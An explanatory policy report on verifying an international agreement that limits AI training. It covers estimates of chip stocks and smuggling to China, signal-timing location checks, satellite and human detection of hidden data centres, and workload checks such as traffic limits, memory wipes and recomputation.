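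Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing sellers' revenue by estimated prices. It then allocates the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia has said, for example, that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch's researchers infer each one's share from other evidence. The resulting estimates are probably good enough to rank the owners but much too coarse for a treaty. Even for CoreWeave, a cloud company that publishes unusually detailed figures, the 90% range for its stock at the end of 2025 is 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents.

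A 1% error in the world total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours and 10²⁶ in about two weeks.

The figures are also getting old. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's world total in January, before the larger figure appeared. A later breakdown by Epoch AI goes up to the end of 2025, when Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute it tracked. Epoch AI's newest release, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), came out in September, but it estimates how much compute five leading developers use and does not update the ownership total. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so the stock in December 2026 is presumably well above 20 million H100 equivalents.

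The companies that own or use a chip may also be based outside the country where it is located. For example, an American company can keep chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A count of the chips in China would include smuggled chips if inspectors found them, but it would miss those rented abroad. An agreement would have to specify whether chips count against the state where they are located or the state whose companies use them.

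Chips in transit also complicate the count. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import to the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A verifier comparing shipments out of Taiwan with arrivals on the mainland might have concluded that these chips had disappeared. The ownership figures also leave out Nvidia's inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and count a chip as sold when it reaches the server maker, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

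### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name the source, which is probably Epoch AI. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

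The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips both by counting chips that left the legal trade and by counting sales in China. The two counts should be about the same, because each smuggled chip has to leave the legal trade somewhere, and then somebody in China has to obtain it, usually from a dealer.

To estimate the departures, the researchers added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, equal to about 141,000 H100s. The other is the gap in Megaspeed's stock, equal to about 111,000. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected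 smuggling. Their central assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

Much of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate. If 200,000 of the allegedly smuggled chips really reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a true total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply two million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and says the evidence can't settle the matter.

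The sales estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The ranges are again wide, with 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The estimate then adds chips that buyers imported without a dealer, assuming that about 82% of the trade goes through dealers. This method follows an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), whose researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

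The estimate based on departures had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on sales had a median of 700,000. Their agreement is only partly reassuring because some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence. Both also rely on journalists and prosecutors, so both could miss a smuggling ring that neither group detected. The researchers acknowledge that averaging the two estimates also narrows the final range. The table compares their figures with those of CNAS and of an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS estimate into 2025.

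| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Trade records show smuggling routes better than they show volume. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, about 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case.

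Even the seller may be unable to supply the missing figures. On 3 December 2026 senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that he could not or would not tell them. Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire wants investigators to search the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. A treaty verifier would have to do the same for the whole world. This may be somewhat easier for recent sales, because since November Washington has required licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

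### Checking location by signal timing

A chip could also help to report where it is. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with an answer that only its own secret key could produce. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the distance d must satisfy

d ≤ (300,000 km per second × t) / 2.

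Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in five milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres, which rules out China. A reply from Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Delays in real networks can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. Timing would also be a poor way to tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen, because thirty kilometres add only a fifth of a millisecond to the round trip, less than the ordinary variation in many networks.

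Tavenner reports that Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared this method with other ways to enforce export controls. They considered inspections in person, by post and by video, software that tracks inventory, and several ways to locate a chip, including satellite navigation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Video inspection, for example, is insecure because an owner can stage what the camera records, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes.

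The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for the two surviving methods, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. CSET recommends signal timing with a small number of physical inspections, which are especially useful for following up suspicious results.

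The unanimous result across ten million scenarios can show that the ranking survives changes in the assumed costs and smuggling rates, but the scenarios all come from the same model and would share any mistake in its structure. Feldgoise also says that signal timing has serious limitations. IAPS points out that it is of little use while chips are in shipment or storage, because a chip without power can't reply. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could not have replied while they were in their boxes.

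The secret key is another weak point. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. In small-scale tests, their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but it is unknown whether that would hold for millions of chips.

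American officials enforcing export controls want leads, so a cheap system that finds some smugglers is a success even if it misses others. A treaty verifier wants to know that nothing important is missing, and faces a government with far more skill and money than a smuggling ring. Signal timing would still be useful to the verifier, mainly because it produces a list of chips that have stopped replying. Inspectors could then ask to see those chips, whether or not they still work. Chips that never joined the system, including those already smuggled, would not be on the list.

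### How much China could divert

The AI Futures Project estimates that, in its Plan A scenario, China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without clear detection, even with all these methods combined. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the scenario on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

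The range is about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents when applied to a stock of 20.2 million. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the same percentages give a range of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median before allowing for detection was about 1.5 million.

These figures look optimistic beside the smuggling estimates. By the end of 2025, smugglers had taken roughly 3% of the world's compute to China, twice the top of the range, and what happened at Megaspeed is still unclear despite Nvidia's customer records. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because smuggled chips in China are mostly for sale to anyone who can pay, and a government would still have to gather them into a secret programme and hide them from foreign intelligence. Under an agreement, both governments could also compel companies to disclose their records, which no investigator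 can do worldwide today.

The group replies to critics that a covert programme of this size would fall far behind. In one branch of the scenario, the programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the declared projects have about 200 million and use roughly half of them for AI research. If progress depends mainly on compute, a team with a two-hundredth of the research compute should advance far more slowly. Better algorithms could narrow the gap if they leaked to the covert team, so the plan restricts algorithmic progress and lets the declared projects grow mainly by adding chips. One critic asked what would stop the covert team from inventing the forbidden algorithms itself. The group's case depends on the team having too little compute to do so quickly. The group worries much more about covert programmes if the deal comes after AI has taken over much of the research.

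A covert programme that is far behind is also reassuring only if the declared projects keep advancing. At 40% of their rated speed, 500,000 H100s would pass 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed ceilings, in about two months. If a treaty held everyone else below that ceiling, the covert programme would then be ahead.

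## Finding hidden data centres

A covert programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents might fit in a few large buildings, but it would use as much electricity as a city. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), so half a million would draw about 650 MW, roughly two-thirds of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the buildings. Both the power supply and the heat could help a rival find a site of this size. But a far smaller site, which might look much like a supermarket from outside, could also break a strict treaty.

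### What a data centre gives away

Large data centres have a fairly recognisable layout from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes this layout for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. The main hall is usually the biggest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof. It often has a substation for grid power, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment nearby. A warehouse can be just as big, but usually has only lorries and loading bays around its edges.

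The cooling equipment is especially useful because its size depends on how much heat the chips produce. Epoch AI counts the cooling units at a site and estimates its power from them. For Colossus, a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, the Federation of American Scientists reports that this method gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the site could hold anywhere from about 150,000 to 380,000 H100s.

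Satellites can detect a data centre more easily while it is being built than once it is running. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, satellite images show fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced a data centre there. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. Images of a half-built hall can also help analysts estimate how many rows of racks it will hold. Once the roof is on, there may be little to see except parked cars. If a state finished a secret site before an agreement began, inspectors could no longer use new satellite images to watch it being built.

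Company records and staff can also reveal a data centre. It needs many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' public statements and private documents. It also needs staff, from researchers to cooling technicians, who may remember working there.

### What a rival can collect, and with whose permission

Satellites can photograph a whole country without anyone's permission. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes. Such images have also exposed large projects in closed states. According to an article from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, researchers without security clearances found three missile silo fields in northern China within a month by looking for distinctive domes. The fields had room for 320 silos, and US Strategic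 Command quickly confirmed the finds.

Data centres have no feature as distinctive as those domes. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large ones without already knowing where they were, because they may look too much like other buildings. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual". Ordinary satellite images also can't show the chips inside, and clouds can block the view.

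Infrared satellites can show whether a site is active. SatVu, a British company, took a thermal image of the largest cryptocurrency mine in the United States and could tell which chillers and transformers were working, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Such an image would be good evidence against a state that falsely claimed to have shut down a data centre. It would be weaker evidence that a warm building was doing AI work, since cryptocurrency machines also give off heat.

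Aircraft and drones can pick out details a few centimetres across and look at a building from the side. A commissioned flight photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis when the company had permits for only 15. But a state can close its airspace, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this makes aircraft least useful against governments, which are the most likely owners of large hidden sites.

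Electricity records can reveal a data centre's heavy load, which hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. In the United States alone, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, so a steady load is only a reason to investigate further. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* classes energy monitoring as a national technical means, but this seems right only for rough estimates made from outside the country. To read the meters, a rival would need the local utility's help, and if the state controls the utility, the readings would come from the government under suspicion.

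Koopmanschap and Barten also consider intercepted network traffic and vibration sensors. Neither is much use for searching a whole country. Most of the telltale traffic between training chips stays inside the site. The sensors have to be near a site that someone already suspects, though they may help to confirm an underground facility.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that financial intelligence could reveal chip rentals and hiring. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, that would track key points in AI infrastructure for signs that somebody was preparing a large training run. These methods need data from banks, suppliers and customs offices, so they work best when a purchase crosses a border. A state that bought equipment from its own companies through its own banks would leave much less evidence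 for a rival to find.

People can explain what a building is for, which a photograph can't show. Spies can gather this information without the host's consent, at some risk to themselves and their sources. Formal interviews with researchers require the host's cooperation. Whistleblowers need a safe way to come forward, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes secure channels for anonymous reports. It also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pretend to be recruiting for a covert project to see who accepts. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers could be effective even if a state split its work among fairly small clusters, which satellites would be little help in finding.

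Most of these methods only identify suspected sites. Inspectors then have to go inside, which requires the host state's consent and, under the MIRI draft, apparently its vote. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors check the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

### Why detection weakens below 10,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of how small a site satellites can find rests largely on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. It recognised every data centre in his sample with a capacity above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

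The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be well below 10 MW. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it is based on. If there were 30, the true miss rate could be almost 10%, while with 300 it would be unlikely to exceed 1%.

Recognising a known data centre is also easier than finding an unknown one. Suppose a country has 200,000 large buildings and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would have to check 2,000 false leads before they could say they had found no hidden data centres. This may be why the Federation of American Scientists is much less hopeful than Clymer's result suggests.

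Koopmanschap and Barten examine sites of four sizes, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide them. They expect satellites to find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which draws at least 100 MW and needs cooling equipment to match.

Satellites are expected to find most sites with 10,000 AI chips. Such a site could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out. There are also fairly few candidate sites. A 2023 survey estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though it probably missed many in China.

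A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can do without cooling towers and use air-cooled chillers, the long metal boxes found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Aerial photographs might settle some doubtful cases, but most of what they would show is ordinary. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the sort of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Millions of businesses use about as much power as it does.

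The last column of the table shows how much training each site could do in 90 days at 40% of the chips' rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | What else looks similar | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Large cryptocurrency mines | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or water-cooled chillers | Some factories and large campuses | 3 × 10²⁵ |
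| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Millions of ordinary businesses | 3 × 10²³ |

A detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be low enough for a loose cap such as Aguirre's, which a single site of that size would take years to reach. But a site a tenth as big could pass the MIRI draft's limit in a month, so verifying that limit would require finding sites that satellites probably can't distinguish from hotels.

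The amount of compute that could escape satellite detection will also rise if chips become more efficient. Detection depends on the size of the building and its cooling equipment, which depend on power, so the limit is better expressed as roughly 10 MW than as a number of chips. If a new chip did twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site could hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed for a violation.

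### Unadvertised sites and hidden ones

The evidence so far concerns data centres that their owners made no special effort to hide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI finds large sites from satellite images, permits and other public sources. Most of the owners applied for permits and built in plain view, but didn't publish a full account of what they were building. Epoch AI concluded that one site was running 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, basing this partly on turbines that looked connected and partly on Musk's tweets.

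Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that, even with this sort of help, the sites on its map held only about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered. The project concentrated on the largest sites, so the other 85% is not necessarily secret. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. If they are right, an honest declaration would include most of what is missing from the map. The remaining 1%, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for one site of 100,000 and ten of 10,000.

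A government hiding a site would know roughly what its rival was looking for and could plan around it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. They base a rough upper bound on the number of chips that nobody has traced to an owner, probably about a million, but this is too high to be very reassuring. They admit that concealment needs more study. Clymer's result doesn't help much, because a classifier that recognises ordinary data centres may fail on one designed to look like something else.

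### How many people would have to keep quiet

The more optimistic researchers reply that a state would have to defeat every method at once. A building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power, and if the electricity records look normal, someone who worked there may still talk. But adding methods helps a great deal only when some of them still work against a state that has prepared for them. Suppose four methods each have a 40% chance of finding a particular site and fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If the state's precautions cut each method's chance to 10%, the combined chance falls to about 34%.

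The human sources look like the best candidates, because a large data centre involves so many people. Scher and colleagues point to researchers, operators, cooling technicians and outside vendors. If each of n people has an independent chance q of revealing the site in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 500 people has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If fear or loyalty reduces each person's chance to 0.05%, the total falls to about 22%. It is also about 22% for a site with only 50 people at the original 0.5%. Small sites are therefore harder to find through people as well as through satellites, though size makes less difference to detection through people.

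Nobody knows the value of q for a secret AI programme, but it is probably lower in China than in the United States. An American engineer who discovered an illegal data centre could tell a journalist or a member of Congress and would have a good chance of being heard, though they might well be prosecuted. A Chinese engineer would have no free press to turn to and could be charged with espionage for contacting a foreign government. An agreement could give both engineers a legal right to report violations, but the Chinese engineer would have to trust a government that was secretly breaking the agreement to respect that right. The United States can therefore rely less than China on whistleblowers to reveal the other side's violations.

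Closed governments can't count on keeping a data centre secret for ever. If the chance of exposure stayed at 22% a year, the chance of being exposed within five years would be 71%. That would matter much more to a state planning a long programme than to one that needed a single 90-day training run.

Foreign spies could make up for some of the missing whistleblowers, but recruiting them may become harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where case officers, who recruit and meet foreign agents, will operate. It also argues that human sources will become more important because AI will flood other channels with disinformation. If both predictions are right, states will depend more on agents who are harder to reach.

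Human sources can also be wrong, and a false report of a hidden data centre could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a British inquiry from 2004 as a guide to how agencies have looked for secret weapons programmes. The inquiry described successes, including the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, but found that some of Britain's main human sources on Iraq had been unreliable.

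Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than outside researchers can, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, but the public has no way to know. A government that found a hidden data centre by secret means might have to choose between proving the violation and protecting its method. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice during the American presidential campaign of 1960, when Democrats accused the government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of the campaign, he had strong evidence from the secret Corona spy satellites that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, but he kept quiet to protect the programme.

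## Telling permitted from forbidden work on known chips

Even if a state has declared all its data centres and inspectors have counted every chip, the chips could train a forbidden model overnight and return to answering customers' questions in the morning. An inspector standing beside them would notice no difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats telling training from inference at the level of the chip as a hard problem, because both consist of basic arithmetic.

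### Switching data centres off

An agreement could avoid the need to tell permitted from forbidden work by banning all work on the chips. If a data centre has to shut down, inspectors only need to confirm that its power is off, not merely low. A site with 100,000 H100s normally draws about 130 MW, but 260 of those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days on about a third of a megawatt. A shutdown reveals almost nothing about a state's models, but it ends every service that the chips provided.

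A rule that permits inference and forbids training would keep AI services running, but the verifier would have to know what the chips were computing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools for this are not ready to deploy. A treaty that halted training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let governments switch the data centres back on for inference.

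An agreement could also limit the share of compute that goes into research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every job and publish the totals. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They concede that the basic logs would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm so large a cut, but far too inaccurate to enforce the MIRI draft treaty's limit on a single training run. If 100,000 H100s ran for 90 days at half their rated speed, 6% of their output would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 23 times that limit.

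### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as fixing a software fault, many times. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. Only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense. Generating the attempts is inference, and it accounts for much of the computation.

This creates a loophole in a ban on training. A state could generate the attempts on its monitored chips and use a much smaller number of undeclared chips to adjust the weights. Joshua Clymer thinks this might let training continue at close to its former efficiency under the checks that exist as prototypes (*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*).

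The loophole requires the monitored chips to run one new set of weights after another, because the model changes after every adjustment. A rule that allowed inference only with approved, fixed weights would forbid this, and the verifier could enforce it by checking which weights produced each output. Even under that rule, a state could use an approved model to write training material for a different model elsewhere, since approved models are meant to write text.

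According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the distinction between training and inference may also stop being a reliable boundary for rules, because models increasingly do better with more compute at inference and fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. A halt to training would not prevent gains from longer inference.

### How tight the checks have to be

A verifier can rule out a violation without classifying every operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which the operator shows that permitted work accounts for most of the chips' time and that too little is left over for a violation. For the site with 100,000 H100s, ruling out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would mean accounting for about 99.7% of the work. That is hard even for an honest operator, partly because chips often repeat calculations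 during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the declared job needs. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the site couldn't reach the threshold in 90 days even if all its work were forbidden.

How much the checks need to slow training also depends on how many chips a state hides. If it hides one chip in every thousand, slowing training on the other 999 by a factor of 1,000 would make them together about as useful for training as the hidden one, and slowing them further would gain little. If the checks slowed training only tenfold, the monitored chips would still be as useful as about 100 hidden ones.

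| Method | What a clean result shows | Main cost | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic limits | Racks can't exchange full training updates quickly | Less room for images, video and other large files | Almost nothing |
| Memory wipes | The machine held nothing else at that moment | From under an hour to a day of lost work per wipe | Almost nothing |
| Taps and recomputation | The sampled outputs came from the declared model | Storage, spare chips and reproducible software | Weights, methods and users' data, if the checking computer leaks |
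| Zero-knowledge proofs | The sampled outputs came from the declared model | Perhaps a million times the original calculation | Little beyond the statement proved |
| Chip security features | A particular program ran on a particular chip | Low on chips that already have them | Little, if the chip is sound |

### Limiting traffic between racks

When many racks of chips train one model, each rack computes an update to the model's weights and sends it to the others. Racks doing inference mostly receive and send text. A limit on network traffic can therefore obstruct training while having little effect on inference.

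An update for a model with a trillion parameters (weights) is a terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. Clymer puts the fast connections between racks at about 400 gigabytes a second, which would carry the update in two and a half seconds. At 10 megabytes a second, it would take about 28 hours, and a normal training run needs thousands of updates. At 100 kilobytes a second, the strictest limit Clymer considers, one update would take almost four months.

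Chatbots could probably run under even the strictest limit. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month and had roughly three million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If the work were spread evenly over racks of 100, each rack would take in about 6,000 tokens, or some 20 kilobytes, a second. But this is an average for text. Video and AI agents that work by looking at a computer screen would need far more.

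Traffic limits don't require anyone to read the traffic or see the model. If a group of chips can't communicate fast enough to join a larger run, it doesn't matter how incomplete its owner's account of the work is. But training doesn't always need that much communication. Researchers have published methods in which machines exchange smaller updates less often, and a rough calculation from one such project suggests that a limit of 10 megabytes a second might slow a trillion-parameter run only about tenfold. Nobody has tested this on thousands of racks, so the real slowdown could be much larger.

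Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes that the operator divide its chips into small groups with limited outside connections, and that a router assign each incoming request to a group at random. This would make it harder to spread one training job over several groups.

### Wiping the memory

A rack with slow connections can still train a model on its own, building up progress over days. Periodic memory wipes would destroy that progress. For each wipe, the verifier sends the machine a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. The machine can answer only if it has stored all the data, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Afterwards the operator reloads an approved model.

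Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early experiments measuring how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could generate the data for a wipe. From this, the company estimated that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 chips, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive that should have written 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours. This often-repeated figure is projected from a single drive, not measured on a rack. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the time, as might keeping the disks outside the machines that need wiping.

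It is also unclear how much memory would escape. Amodo Design expects less than one gibibyte, about a billion bytes. A more pessimistic reading of its figures leaves about 110 terabytes in a full rack, because drives contain spare memory that a computer can't normally reach but a determined owner might. The difference matters because the full training state of a very large model, including the extra numbers that training keeps for each weight, takes up about 10 to 20 terabytes and would fit in the larger space several times over.

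Clymer would like wipes every few minutes, but the procedure takes 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up 3% of the machine's time and could still be useful alongside a traffic limit. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, a rack could take in less than nine gigabytes between wipes, which is under 1% of a trillion-parameter model, and each wipe would erase anything learned but not yet sent out.

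### Recording the traffic and recomputing a sample

Network taps let the verifier check the work itself. Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes the procedure in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. A device on the cable between a group of servers and the outside world calculates a hash of the passing traffic. A hash is a short string of digits that would change if anyone altered the data, but doesn't reveal the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic.

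Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching traffic into a sealed computer inside the data centre. The computer checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded output. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that. Since the operator can't predict which records the verifier will pick, it has to be able to account for all of them.

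The sealed computer can be fairly small. If it has 1% of the data centre's computing power, and runs the work ten times less efficiently because its chips are of a different make, it can recheck 0.1% of all computations. The chance of catching at least one of n illicit computations is then

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

Checking a random one in every 1,000 computations gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 illicit computations, and a 95% chance if there are 3,000. How much illicit work an operator could do before being caught depends on the size of each computation. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) to process a million tokens. If no computation could be larger than that, 3,000 of them would total at most 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. If an operator could present a week's work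 by a whole data centre as one computation, the same sampling rate would be almost worthless.

The formula also assumes that the sealed computer recognises every illicit computation it reruns. If it missed half of them, the chance of catching an operator who ran 3,000 would fall to 78%. It can miss some because the same model can give slightly different outputs on different runs, depending on how the chips round numbers and group requests. Software can make the results repeatable, though Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that this reduces performance by about 5%. In the prototypes that Clymer describes, about 1% of the output could still be wrong without arousing suspicion. Clymer thinks this share needs to fall below 0.01% for recomputation alone to stop hidden training. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests directly measuring how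 much information about other results the output could carry. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less the output could carry.

Honest errors are a problem too. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of computations a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms daily. The agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every alarm as a treaty violation, but dismissing them all as faults would let a cheater blame real violations on malfunctions. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on an investigation that can attribute an alarm to either malfunction or malice, but leaves the details open.

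The taps described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* focus on replies to customers. They can't prevent people from hiding information in incoming requests, because users may type whatever they like. The paper suggests that more taps on the internal network would add protection.

Recomputation also carries the greatest risk of leaks, since the sealed computer has to hold the model and some of its users' conversations. A strict limit on how fast data can leave that computer protects the weights well. At 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to extract. The limit does little to protect smaller secrets, such as a description of a new training method, which might be only ten kilobytes long and take 80 seconds to extract.

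### Putting a bound on every task

A verifier might be able to rule out training without seeing the model. Ordinary inference breaks up into many small, separate tasks. Given a fixed model and its software, anyone can reproduce an answer from a small amount of input with modest computation. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues call such work compartmentalised and argue that frontier training can't be done this way.

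Training a model takes far more data and calculation than answering a request. A request of a million tokens is about two megabytes of data. Reproducing the result of training on a trillion tokens would take a million times as many tokens, and the calculation would grow accordingly. An operator might try to disguise the run as a long series of small tasks, but each task would need the model's current training state as an input, and that state is 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times the size of the request. The operator would therefore have to show that each sampled output follows from a small input and a bounded calculation. It could do this on its own hardware without revealing the weights or the conversation.

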